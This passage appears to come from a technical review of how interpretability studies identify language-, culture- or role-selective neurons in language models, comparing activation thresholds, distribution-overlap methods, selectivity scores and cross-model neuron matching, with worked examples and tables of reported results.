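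Zhao and colleagues modified LAPE to find neurons sensitive to particular cultures in three models that process images and text. After the same kind of filter, they took a pool of low-entropy neurons up to five times the size of the final selection. For each culture, they chose the neurons in the pool with the highest activation rates. This rule gives every culture the same number of neurons, whereas the original method found 836 English neurons and 6,154 Spanish ones in Llama 2 70B. Neuron counts from two studies that both use "LAPE" may therefore not be comparable.

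A filter that pools all layers can also be stricter in some layers than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average share of positive gate activations is 0.16 in layer 17 and 0.48 in layer 31. A minimum rate of 0.5 would be about average in layer 31 and three times the average in layer 17. But this difference can't be the main reason LAPE's neurons concentrate in certain layers. In the first three layers, average rates are between 0.34 and 0.38, and LAPE selects only 56 neurons. In layers 27 and 28, average rates are lower, at about 0.3, but it selects 1,295 there.

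### What a quantile is taken over

LAPE counts activations above zero, then applies its percentile to the resulting rates. A quantile can also replace zero as the activation threshold. A neuron is then active when its value exceeds, for example, the 90th percentile of a reference set, so the result depends on which values are in that set.

The table shows how much difference this makes for neurons A and B from the earlier example, with means of 50 and 40 for A and 0.9 and 0.3 for B. It gives the share of tokens on which each neuron is active, assuming both conditions have the same number of tokens.

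| Activation threshold | A with / without the role | B with / without the role |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 99% / 98% | 100% / 93% |
| One value for both neurons, here 5 | 99% / 96% | 0% / 0% |
| Each neuron's 90th percentile over both conditions | 14% / 6% | 20% / 0% |
| Each neuron's median over both conditions | 60% / 40% | 93% / 7% |
| Each neuron's 90th percentile within each condition | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |

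**Pooling over the whole model** gives one threshold for all neurons. Unlike a fixed number, this threshold adapts to the model's overall activation scale, but within the model it works like the 5 in the table. Neurons with large values are nearly always active and neurons with small values never are, regardless of how selective they are.

**Pooling over a layer** also removes differences in scale between layers, but neurons in the same layer can still have very different scales. Kamruzzaman and colleagues' top-ten rule is an extreme version, applied to one token at a time. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so the top ten are the highest 0.07%.

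**Pooling over one neuron's values in all conditions** removes scale, because multiplying the neuron's values by a positive constant multiplies the threshold by the same constant. Every neuron is then active on 10% of the pooled tokens, so there is no longer any reason to filter out weak neurons. The choice of quantile still matters, because with two conditions of equal size, no neuron can exceed a rate of 20% in either one, and B already reaches this limit. The median separates the conditions much better here because the role shifts the whole distribution. A high percentile is better for neurons that respond strongly but rarely. The conditions should also contribute the same number of tokens, or the larger one will mostly determine the threshold.

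**Pooling over one neuron's values in one condition** discards the information that the analysis needs. If $q_{jk}$ is the 90th percentile of neuron $j$'s values in condition $k$, then by definition

$$P(n_j > q_{jk} \mid k) = 0.10 \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } k$$

All the rates are equal, so each of the $K$ conditions has a share of $1/K$, and every neuron has an entropy of $\ln K$. With seven languages, this is 1.95, however selective the neuron is. Only ties and rounding could produce a ranking. The differences between the conditions are now in the thresholds, which for B are 1.16 with the role and 0.56 without it.

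This mistake is easy to make in code that loads one condition at a time and computes the percentile from whatever is in memory. It can be harder to notice in ReLU models. If a neuron is exactly zero on more than 90% of tokens, its 90th percentile is zero, and the rule reduces to counting positive values.

### Comparing whole distributions

The method in *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* has no activation threshold. It estimates the full distribution of a neuron's gate activations in each language and measures how much area each pair of distributions shares:

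$$S_j[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p_j^k(v),\, p_j^{k'}(v)\big)\,dv$$

$p_j^k(v)$ is the probability density of neuron $j$'s activation at value $v$ in language $k$. The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for completely separate ones. It is about 0.80 for neuron A's two conditions and 0.13 for neuron B's. Multiplying a neuron's values by a constant doesn't change the overlap.

The method then divides the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other is as small as possible. The smaller group becomes the neuron's language set, so a neuron can belong to one language or several. The method selects the neuron if that largest overlap is below a cut-off, which the study set so that 1% of neurons qualified. In Llama-3.1-8B the cut-off was 0.40, which is the overlap between two normal distributions with equal spread and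 means about 1.7 standard deviations apart. Other bounded measures of the difference between distributions selected almost the same neurons.

The main experiments covered Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B-Base, with further tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-8B. The languages were the same seven that Tang and colleagues used with Llama 2. To test a set of neurons, the researchers replaced their activations with the average over the other six languages and measured how much the model's loss increased on text in the target language. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia:

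| Target language | LAPE: neurons | LAPE: increase in loss | Overlap method: neurons | Overlap method: increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 0.004 | 188 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 0.141 | 780 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 0.075 | 616 | 1.843 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 0.918 | 199 | 1.662 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 0.336 | 915 | 0.605 |
| Japanese | 871 | 2.169 | 247 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 715 | 0.332 | 27 | 0.009 |

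Averaged over the languages, the damage per neuron was 4.9 times as large as with LAPE, and 5.4 times as large on FLORES, a set of translated sentences. Replacing these neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in the target language by 4.9 percentage points on a reading test and 9.4 points on maths problems, compared with 2.8 and 7.0 points for LAPE's neurons. Accuracy in the other languages hardly changed.

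The method assigned 27 neurons to Chinese alone and 376 to groups that include Chinese, so Chinese looks like a failure only if shared neurons are ignored. Replacing the activations of the 232 neurons in the Chinese–Japanese group raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Role studies could have a similar problem if they assign each neuron to one persona, because personas such as a surgeon and a medical student may share many neurons and have few of their own.

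The figure of 4.9 depends partly on the choice of replacement value. Setting the activations to zero, as Tang and colleagues did, made the increase in loss smaller for most languages, and more so for the overlap method. The same calculation with zero gives an advantage of about 2.4 times. This is still a clear improvement over LAPE in effect per selected neuron, but about half of the reported factor comes from the replacement value.

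Languages are also an easy case because they differ in vocabulary and often in script, so their activation distributions can be far apart. The distributions for an extravert and an introvert answering the same question in English probably overlap much more. Selecting a fixed 1% of neurons would hide this overlap, so researchers should also report the overlap at the cut-off.

### English neurons below zero

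The two methods differ most on English. Tang and colleagues noticed that LAPE finds few English neurons and suggested that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. The activation distributions point to another possible explanation. The average activation on English text was negative for 70% of the English neurons that the overlap method selected in Llama-3.1-8B, 72% in SmolLM3 and 63% in Qwen3-4B. For the other languages, the share was never above 9%.

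In Llama-3.1-8B, these English neurons averaged 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages. Many of them resemble neuron E, which is barely active in English and active in other languages. Their values on English text were already close to zero, so setting them to zero raised the English loss by only 0.011. Setting them to their average for other languages raised it by 1.466.

Metrics based on positive rates can't detect neurons whose values stay on one side of zero in every language, such as F. The study makes this claim about all such neurons, which is too strong, since a simple difference between positive rates would reveal a neuron like E. The explanation Tang and colleagues suggest may also be partly right, because even the overlap method finds far fewer neurons for English than for French or Indonesian.

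A steering experiment shows that the neurons with negative averages have a distinct effect. The researchers tried to make the model switch languages by setting the source language's neurons to their average for other languages and the target language's neurons to their average for the target language. They split the English neurons by the sign of their average on English text and measured how often the output was in the intended language.

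| English neurons changed | From English to another language | From another language to English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 | 1% | 97% |
| 68 with a positive average | 15% | 96% |
| All with a negative average | 75% | 71% |
| Best 68 with a negative average | 76% | 43% |

The neurons LAPE selected and those with positive averages could turn English on but were almost useless for turning it off. Neurons with negative averages were much better at turning it off, and the result for the best 68 shows that this wasn't due to their number. If something similar is true of personas, a study that counts positive values could find the neurons that produce a persona's style but miss those that suppress it.

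### Negative values and syntax

Kong and colleagues tested directly whether models use negative pre-activations. To find neurons with unusually distributed pre-activations, they standardised each neuron's values to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then measured the Wasserstein distance to a normal distribution. This is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In models with SiLU or GELU, the neurons with the largest distances departed from the normal distribution largely below zero.

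They then took the top 1% of these neurons in each layer and replaced only their negative pre-activations with zero. With SiLU, this changes a gate activation by at most 0.28, but the effects were large. Changing 2% of neurons per layer doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, as did changing 5% in Qwen3 8B. Changing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

To test whether the damage was specific to grammar, they compared it with a change that did as much general harm to the model. They changed the neurons with the most ordinary distributions in the same way, adding more until perplexity had risen as much as it did with the unusual 1%. This took 40% of the neurons in Llama, 50% in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. They then tested whether each model still preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Accuracy dropped sharply only when they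 had changed the unusual 1%, and the drop was smaller in Qwen than in the other two models.

On eight tests of knowledge and reasoning, the pattern in Llama was reversed. The error rate rose by about 11 percentage points with the ordinary 40% and by about 4 points with the unusual 1%. The unusual neurons are therefore unlikely to be more important for everything. The extra errors in Llama's predictions fell mainly on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, rather than on nouns or main verbs.

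These results suggest that a threshold of zero may discard information relevant to studies of semantic roles, because it treats all negative values as the same. Grammatical words help to show who did what to whom, and some of the neurons that process them apparently rely on differences between negative values. The experiment is less informative about typical neurons, whose negative values seem to matter only in large numbers.

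Researchers studying the negative range should consider recording the pre-activation. As SiLU's input increases from a large negative number to zero, its output falls and then rises, so inputs of −5 and −0.07 both give an output of about −0.03. If a neuron's input were −5 for one role and −0.07 for another, its recorded gate activation would be almost the same for both. But the rest of the model receives only the output, so a difference in input that disappears in the output can't affect what the neuron does.

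### Gate activation or gate-up product

LAPE works much worse on the gate-up product than on the gate activation. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compared the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3. The average share of positive gate activations ranged from 0.16 to 0.48 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The average share of positive products was within 0.002 of 0.50 in every layer of both models.

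The researchers used each signal to select neurons, then changed those neurons' gate activations in the same way for every signal. They measured selectivity as the damage to the target language divided by the average damage to the other languages, so a higher number is better.

| Model | Method | Selected from gate activations | Selected from gate-up products | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | LAPE | 22.8 | 4.5 | −80% |
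| Llama-3.1-8B | Overlap | 273.7 | 193.9 | −29% |
| SmolLM3-3B | LAPE | 28.2 | 7.4 | −74% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Overlap | 296.5 | 187.3 | −37% |

A variant of LAPE that also rewards a high maximum rate lost about 90%. According to the study, this happened because the product is positive about half the time in every language, so the rates hardly differ and the entropy is always near its maximum.

The layer averages don't show this on their own, because the sign of a neuron's product is arbitrary. If training is equally likely to produce either sign, the average over thousands of neurons will be close to 50% even when individual neurons' rates are far from 50%.

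The arbitrary sign is a problem for LAPE in any case. Suppose neuron C's rates of 4%, 60%, 12% and 4% came from the gate-up product. Flipping the sign would change them to 96%, 40%, 88% and 96% and raise the neuron's entropy from 0.80 to 1.34, close to the maximum of 1.39. The same neuron would be among the most selective in one version of the model and among the least selective in the other. Flipping the sign changes neither the overlap between distributions nor the absolute difference between two rates.

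This changes the earlier recommendation to record the product for role comparisons. The product is still useful because it includes sign changes in the up branch, but it needs a method that doesn't depend on the neuron's sign, such as the overlap or the absolute difference between rates above the neuron's own median. Researchers using LAPE should apply it to gate activations.

### Neurons that have no value

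Activation rates are harder to define in mixture-of-experts models, which divide a layer's MLP into many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a router chooses a few experts to run. A neuron in an unused expert is neither positive nor negative on that token, because the model doesn't compute its activation.

Zhao and colleagues define the rate as the number of tokens with a positive activation divided by the number of valid tokens, which exclude padding and special markers. In an ordinary model, every neuron has a value on every valid token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the denominator could be all valid tokens or only those that the router sent to the neuron's expert. The two rates are related by

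$$P(a_j > 0 \mid k) = P(\text{expert used} \mid k)\; \times\; P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{expert used},\, k)$$

Suppose the router sends an expert 5% of the tokens under a neutral prompt and 20% under a persona prompt, and one of the expert's neurons is positive on half of the tokens the expert receives under either prompt. The neuron's activation rate over all tokens rises from 2.5% to 10% only because the router sends the expert more tokens. Its rate over the expert's own tokens stays at 50%. If the expert has 2,000 neurons, this change in routing could make all of them look selective. Reporting the expert's share of tokens separately from the neuron's activation rate on those tokens avoids this confusion.

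Filling the gaps with zeros makes sense for calculating a neuron's average contribution, since an unused neuron adds nothing, but it doesn't work for quantiles or distributions. If an expert receives 5% of the tokens, the 90th percentile of each of its neurons becomes zero. In the persona example, 95% of the values in one condition and 80% in the other would be zero. The two distributions would then overlap by at least 0.80 however differently the neuron behaved when its expert was used, so a cut-off of 0.40 would always exclude it.

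LAPE's filter can also cause problems in mixture-of-experts models. Mixtral 8x7B sends each token to two of the eight experts in a layer, so an expert receives 25% of tokens on average, and a neuron's activation rate over all tokens can't exceed its expert's share. A percentile adapts to these lower rates. However, some models also have a few layers without experts, or experts that process every token. Neurons there can have much higher rates, and may make up most of those above the 95th percentile just because the model always runs them.

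## Scoring selectivity so that models can be compared

Activation rates reduce every value to active or inactive. Most other selectivity scores use the values themselves, so they need no activation threshold, but they can depend on a neuron's scale. Whether a score is comparable across models depends on which changes to a neuron's values leave the score unchanged. In the formulas below, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are the mean and standard deviation of a neuron's values with the role, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are those without it.

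### Raw differences and ratios

Adding a constant to all of a neuron's values doesn't change the raw difference, $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, but rescaling them does, as the earlier examples showed.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed the scale by using a ratio. They studied image classifiers, where a class such as "dog" takes the place of a role:

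$$\mathrm{SI} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the highest class mean and $\mu_{-\max}$ is the mean over all other classes. The ratio is 0 for a neuron with the same mean in every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one class. Multiplying all of a neuron's activations by a positive constant leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant to them changes it. Neuron B from the earlier example has means of 0.9 and 0.3, which give a ratio of 0.5. Adding 10 to all its activations would lower the ratio to 0.03, although the two conditions would be just as easy to tell apart.

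The ratio stays between 0 and 1 only if no mean is negative. ReLU guarantees this, but SiLU and GELU can produce negative means. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French neurons selected by the overlap method had an average gate activation of 1.13 in French and −0.03 in the other languages, which would give a ratio of about 1.05. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) handles negative GELU means by taking absolute values in the denominator. But if the denominator is $|\mu_{\max}| + |\mu_{-\max}|$, any neuron whose two means have opposite signs scores exactly 1, even if the means are 0.001 and −0.001.

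Nearly silent neurons are a problem even with ReLU. A neuron that is active on only one token in the whole dataset has a positive mean in one class and zero in the others, so its ratio is 1. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds $10^{-7}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020) uses the same index, which ranges from 0 to 1. The constant is too small to filter out the nearly silent neuron, which still scores 0.999 if its only nonzero activation is 1 and the class has 10,000 tokens.

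The ratio also ignores how much the values vary within a class. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports that the highest ratio of any hidden unit in AlexNet, an early image classifier, was 0.94. The unit's mean for its preferred class was therefore about 32 times its mean for the rest, yet only 11 of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to that class. This precision of 11% is well above chance, which is about 0.1% for AlexNet's 1,000 classes, but too low for the unit to be a reliable detector of its class. Across the network, precision had a correlation of at most 0.38 with any of the three other selectivity measures.

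### Dividing by the spread

The standardised difference includes this variation:

$$d = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_{\text{within}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{within}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_0^2}{2}}$$

It ignores both scale and offset, and gives the 0.5 for neuron A and 3 for neuron B in the first section.

Papers differ in what they divide by. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) divides by the sum of the two standard deviations, which would halve B's score to 1.5. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of emotion in a vision-language model, uses $d$ to compare an emotion with a neutral reference. It also uses a second score, which divides the distance from the overall mean by the overall standard deviation. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) also divides by the standard deviation of all inputs together.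 "Pooled" can refer to either this overall standard deviation or the one within conditions, so papers need to give the formula.

Selectivity scores also depend on whether the standard deviation is computed over tokens or prompts. Siam and colleagues looked for neurons specific to maths or code in Qwen2.5 models. They took the absolute value of each gate-up product, which makes its arbitrary sign irrelevant, and averaged it over each prompt before computing any standard deviation. These averages vary less than the values at single tokens. If the tokens were independent, averaging over 50 of them would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of about 7, so a difference in means of 0.1 standard deviations over tokens would become 0.7 over prompts. A model whose tokeniser splits the same text into more tokens could get higher scores for this reason alone.

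### The ceiling on the standardised difference

Dividing by the overall standard deviation limits how high the score can go, because the gap between the conditions adds to the overall variance. If a share $p$ of the inputs has the role, then

$$\sigma_{\text{all}}^2 = p\,\sigma_1^2 + (1-p)\,\sigma_0^2 + p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0)^2$$

A larger gap therefore increases the denominator of the score along with the numerator. For a neuron with the same spread in both conditions, the new score $D$ is

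$$D = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_{\text{all}}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{1 + p(1-p)\,d^2}}, \qquad |D| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

The limit on the right applies even if the spreads differ. It is lowest when the two groups are the same size:

| Share of inputs with the role | Highest possible score | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.00 | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| 1/3 | 2.12 | 0.49 | 1.73 |
| 1/7 | 2.86 | 0.49 | 2.07 |
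| 1/100 | 10.05 | 0.50 | 2.87 |

Siam and colleagues used 800 target prompts and 1,600 others, so no neuron in their study could score above 2.12. With equal groups, a cut-off of 2.1 would reject every neuron. Class balance hardly changes A's score, but it changes B's by more than 1 even though B itself stays the same.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports that the Japanese neurons it selected in Llama-3.1-8B had an average gap of 2.17 pooled standard deviations between Japanese and the other languages. One seventh of the tokens were Japanese, so the largest possible gap was 2.86. If half the tokens had been Japanese, a neuron with a gap of 2.17 would instead have had a gap of about 1.7.

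The ceiling does not change the order of neurons with equal spreads, so it matters mainly for fixed cut-offs and for comparisons between studies. Using $d$ as defined above avoids the ceiling. However, some software weights the two variances in $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ by group size, which makes $d$ depend on class balance when the spreads differ. For a neuron that is always zero without the role and has a mean and standard deviation of 1 with it, the weighted $d$ is 1.4 if half of the inputs have the role and 3.2 if a tenth do. With equal weights, $d$ is 1.4 in both cases.

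Pearson correlation is closely related to these scores. Label each input 1 if it has the role and 0 if it doesn't, and correlate the labels with the neuron's values. The result is

$$r = \sqrt{p(1-p)}\;D$$

The correlation can't exceed 1, but it is low for rare roles. B's correlation is 0.83 when half the tokens have the role and 0.29 when 1% do. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used the square of this correlation, which it calls the reduction in variance, to test whether neurons responded to parts of speech, dependency roles and several hundred other labels. A rare label can get a low score in such a test even if the neuron separates its tokens from the rest well.

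### Neurons that standardising misjudges

A nearly silent neuron can have a large standardised difference because its standard deviation is tiny. Suppose a neuron's gate input averages −10 with the role and −9 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each condition. SiLU turns these inputs into gate activations of about −0.0005 and −0.0011. Its $d$ has a magnitude of roughly 3, as high as B's, although the role changes its gate activation by less than 0.001.

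Siam and colleagues add $10^{-6}$ to the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero but would change this neuron's score by less than 1%. A larger constant would work, but a value that suits one model could be too large or too small for another. A floor set relative to the layer, such as a tenth of the layer's median standard deviation, adapts to each model. For gate-up products, the floor should apply to the standard deviation times the length of the output vector, because the scale of the product alone is arbitrary.

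Heavy tails cause the opposite error. The neuron from the earlier example has a value of 10 on 10% of tokens with the role and 2% of tokens without it, and zero elsewhere. It is active five times as often with the role, but its $d$ is only 0.34, lower than A's, because the rare large values raise the standard deviation along with the mean. This could affect many of the neurons that interest researchers most. Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons with close counterparts in other models tend to have very skewed, heavy-tailed inputs to their activation function. These inputs are usually negative and occasionally very positive, while the inputs of most other neurons look roughly normally distributed.

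*FearCaut-Qwen* combines four scores to address the weaknesses of individual ones. Besides the two standardised differences, it measures how often a neuron is in the top 1% of its layer and how informative the neuron's distribution of values is about the emotion. It then adds up the neuron's ranks under the four scores (a Borda count). This reduces the influence of an error in only one score, but the two standardised differences both divide by a standard deviation and may share the problems above. The top-1% score also depends on the neuron's scale relative to the rest of its layer.

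### Ranks and overlap

Heavy tails matter less if the score uses only the order of the values. One such score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen value with the role is higher than a randomly chosen value without it. The AUC is 0.5 for an uninformative neuron, 0.64 for A and 0.98 for B. A neuron whose values are reliably lower with the role has an AUC near 0, so the distance from 0.5 measures selectivity in either direction.

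Average precision also uses only the order of the inputs. It sorts them from the highest value to the lowest, calculates the share of inputs so far that have the role at each input that has it, and averages these shares. For an uninformative neuron it is roughly $p$, so it depends on class balance. B's average precision is about 0.98 with equal groups and 0.91 when only a tenth of the inputs have the role. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, Harada and Hamada (2026) used it to find neurons for the Big Five personality traits in models including Llama 3 8B. They sorted 60 questionnaire items by a neuron's pre-activation on the last token and checked whether the items for one trait came first. This method can't find neurons whose pre-activation falls for a trait, because that trait's items come last.

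With so few items, some neurons will look selective by chance. If none of the roughly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3 8B carried any information about a trait with 12 of the 60 items, around 1,000 would still have an AUC above 0.77. That is about as many as Harada and Hamada selected per trait for their analysis of layers, where they took the top 1,000. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the scores would show how much of the observed selectivity exceeds chance.

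Even selectivity that is clearly above chance doesn't prove that a neuron has learned a role. *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties* (2019), a neuroscience study, simulated networks with random connections and found that between 14% and 82% of cells had an AUC outside the range expected from shuffled labels. Their AUCs differed from 0.5 by 0.04 on average, not far below the 0.05 to 0.08 in recordings from real neurons.

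Applying a strictly increasing function to a neuron's values, such as a logarithm when all the values are positive, does not change AUC or average precision. But SiLU's output first falls and then rises as its input increases, so a neuron's pre-activation and gate activation can have different AUCs.

The overlap between two distributions is unaffected by increasing transformations too. It also has a simple interpretation. Someone who guesses the condition from one value, with both conditions equally likely, is right at best with probability

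$$1 - \frac{\text{overlap}}{2}$$

This gives the 60% for A and 93% for B in the first section. Unlike AUC, overlap does not show whether the role raises or lowers the values, but it can detect a difference in spread when the typical values are the same.

Researchers estimate overlap from histograms, and the choice of bins can make the estimate depend on scale again. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* uses 400 bins covering three standard deviations on either side of each neuron's mean. Reducing the number to 50 left the selected set almost unchanged, and even 10 bins gave a similar set. But extreme values can make the bins too wide. In the earlier prompt-length example, a spike raised a residual coordinate's standard deviation to about 1,230. Each bin would then be about 18 wide, and nearly all the ordinary values would fall into one or two bins, regardless of how the role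 affected them. Spacing the bins by quantiles avoids this.

Estimating overlap also requires many values. With 60 questionnaire items and 400 bins, few items would share a bin, so almost every neuron would appear to separate the traits.

| Score | What leaves it unchanged | Affected by class balance? | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | Adding a constant | No | 10 | 0.6 |
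| Ratio of means | Multiplying by a positive constant | No | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Standardised difference, equally weighted spread within conditions | Both | No | 0.5 | 3 |
| Standardised difference, overall spread | Both | Yes | 0.49 | 1.66 |
| Pearson correlation with the role label | Both | Yes | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| AUC | Any increasing transformation | No | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Average precision | Any increasing transformation | Yes | 0.63 | 0.98 |
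| Overlap (lower is more selective) | Any increasing transformation | No | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The values assume equal groups. Only the raw difference ranks A above B. AUC and overlap seem the best defaults for comparing model families, with $d$ as a good alternative for neurons whose values are roughly normal.

### A direct test of scale

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* tested how much scale matters by replacing overlap with five other measures of the distance between distributions and keeping the rest of the method the same. Jensen–Shannon divergence, squared Hellinger distance and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic are bounded and do not depend on the scale of a neuron's values. Wasserstein distance and energy distance grow when those values are multiplied by a constant larger than 1.

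The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B on Wikipedia. The Jaccard index is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Selectivity is again the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in the others.

| Measure | Neurons selected | Jaccard index with the overlap set | Increase in loss, target language | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 2,972 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 198 |
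| Jensen–Shannon | 2,999 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 202 |
| Squared Hellinger | 3,066 | 0.92 | 1.29 | 207 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 2,970 | 0.99 | 1.17 | 201 |
| Wasserstein | 5,603 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 81 |
| Energy distance | 4,797 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Wasserstein, top 2,972 | 2,972 | not reported | 0.62 | 117 |
| Energy distance, top 2,972 | 2,972 | not reported | 0.77 | 156 |

The choice among the bounded measures made almost no difference. The two that depend on scale lost 59% and 39% of the selectivity.

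The Jaccard indices are low, but given the sizes of the sets, 0.47 means that the Wasserstein set contained about 92% of the neurons selected by overlap. The energy distance set contained about 96%. Both sets also included thousands of other neurons, which accounts for part of the loss in selectivity.

The last two rows correct for this by keeping only the highest-ranked neurons. With equal numbers of neurons, the loss of selectivity shrinks to 41% for Wasserstein and 21% for energy distance, and the target language is still damaged much less than with the overlap set. The ranking itself is therefore part of the problem. According to the study, it puts the neurons with the largest variance first.

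The mathematics supports this explanation. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the Wasserstein distance is the raw difference between the means, so it would put A far ahead of B. For small differences, energy distance is proportional to the raw difference times the standardised difference. Relative to scale, it therefore gives more weight than Wasserstein distance to how well the neuron separates the conditions, which may be why it did better.

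This test took place inside one model. Comparing raw differences between model families, whose typical scales also differ, could be worse.

### Matching neurons between models

All of these scores compare one neuron's values under two conditions. If two models turn out to have equally many selective neurons, it is still unclear whether those neurons respond to the same things. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared neurons across models directly. They ran the same text through two models and correlated every neuron $u$ in one with every neuron $v$ in the other:

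$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \frac{u_t - \mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{v_t - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Here $t$ runs over $N$ positions in the text. Each neuron is standardised with its own mean and standard deviation, so the models don't need a common activation scale.

Comparing neurons' activations across models on the same text requires common positions, but different tokenisers split text differently. Dravid and colleagues solved this by representing the text as bytes and keeping only the token boundaries that both tokenisers share. If one model reads "surgeon" as a single token and the other as "surge" and "on", the whole word becomes one position, and the second model's two activations are averaged. A neuron with values of 0 and 6 on the two pieces gets a 3. Averaging can obscure a neuron's response to the end of a word, but role studies could use the same alignment to ensure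 their labels cover the same stretches of text in every model.

Two neurons count as a match if each is the other's most highly correlated neuron. Dravid and colleagues call these Rosetta Neurons. They used about 10 million tokens and paired models of similar size from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches followed a power law in the number of neurons $x$:

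$$|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha \approx 0.5 \text{ to } 0.7$$

Doubling the number of neurons therefore increased the matches by about 40% to 60%. Over the whole range, from 40,000 to 2 million neurons (a 50-fold increase), the formula implies 7 to 15 times as many matches. Larger models have more neurons in common, but these are a smaller share of the total.

A larger model also offers more candidates, so the number of matches could grow partly because the search is larger. Two controls make this unlikely. Untrained networks had very few matches, and the number did not grow systematically with size. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the positions in one of two trained models, which keeps each neuron's distribution but destroys the correspondence between the texts, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. Accepting pairs in which each neuron was among the other's top few candidates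 gave more matches but similar exponents.

There is therefore good evidence for growth slower than the number of neurons, but the exact exponents are less certain. Although the fits have $R^2$ values around 0.99, some curves have only three points, and many smooth curves would fit three points well.

Dravid and colleagues explain the exponent with a model in which features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most important features get neurons mostly to themselves, and the rest share neurons in ways that differ from model to model. Let $s$ be the variance a neuron gets from its main feature divided by the variance from everything else. If two models have neurons for the same feature, with ratios $s$ and $s'$, the expected correlation is

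$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s')}}$$

It is 0.5 if both ratios are 1 and 0.9 if both are 9. If the importance of the $r$-th feature falls as $r^{-\beta}$, the number of matches grows as $x^{1/\beta}$, so the measured exponents correspond to a $\beta$ between about 1.4 and 2. Simulations reproduced these exponents, but $\beta$ is in effect fitted to the result because nobody has independently measured feature importance in a real model.

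The model also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as language models get larger. To test this, Dravid and colleagues took the cosine between each neuron's output vector and the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and measured how much a few tokens stood out. This score does not depend on the length of the output vector. It rose with model size for matched neurons and stayed near zero for the others.

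One case study used a single matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection of functions in six programming languages. The neuron's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, compared with 0.09 for an unmatched neuron that also seemed to respond to JavaScript and 0.06 for random selection. The matched neuron was chosen because it responded strongly to JavaScript in other text, so its score shows how selective a matched neuron can be, not how selective one typically is.

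Gurnee and colleagues had earlier used a stricter criterion on models that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any single neuron in another model, subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of that model's neurons, and required the average difference to exceed 0.5. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons in a GPT-2 medium model passed. This count is not comparable with the count of mutual nearest neighbours, because two neurons can be mutual nearest neighbours despite a low correlation if neither has a better match.

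Extreme values can make unrelated neurons appear to match. If two otherwise unrelated neurons both have a value of 500 on the first token of every 1,000-token text and vary with a standard deviation of 1 elsewhere, their correlation is above 0.99. This problem could arise in practice, since Gurnee and colleagues found 105 universal neurons that respond to the start-of-text token. Removing tokens with extreme values before computing correlations would show which matches depend on them.

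In gated models, the sign of a neuron's gate-up product is arbitrary, so if this product is the recorded signal, two equivalent neurons can have a correlation near −1. A search for the highest correlation will miss such pairs. Using the absolute correlation avoids this.

For roles, the natural next step would be to match neurons between models on ordinary text and then compare role scores within each pair. If agent-selective neurons in one model were usually paired with agent-selective neurons in another, that would be much stronger evidence of similarity than equal counts of such neurons. This comparison would still leave out most neurons, as well as roles that models represent with groups of neurons.

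### Selective but unimportant neurons

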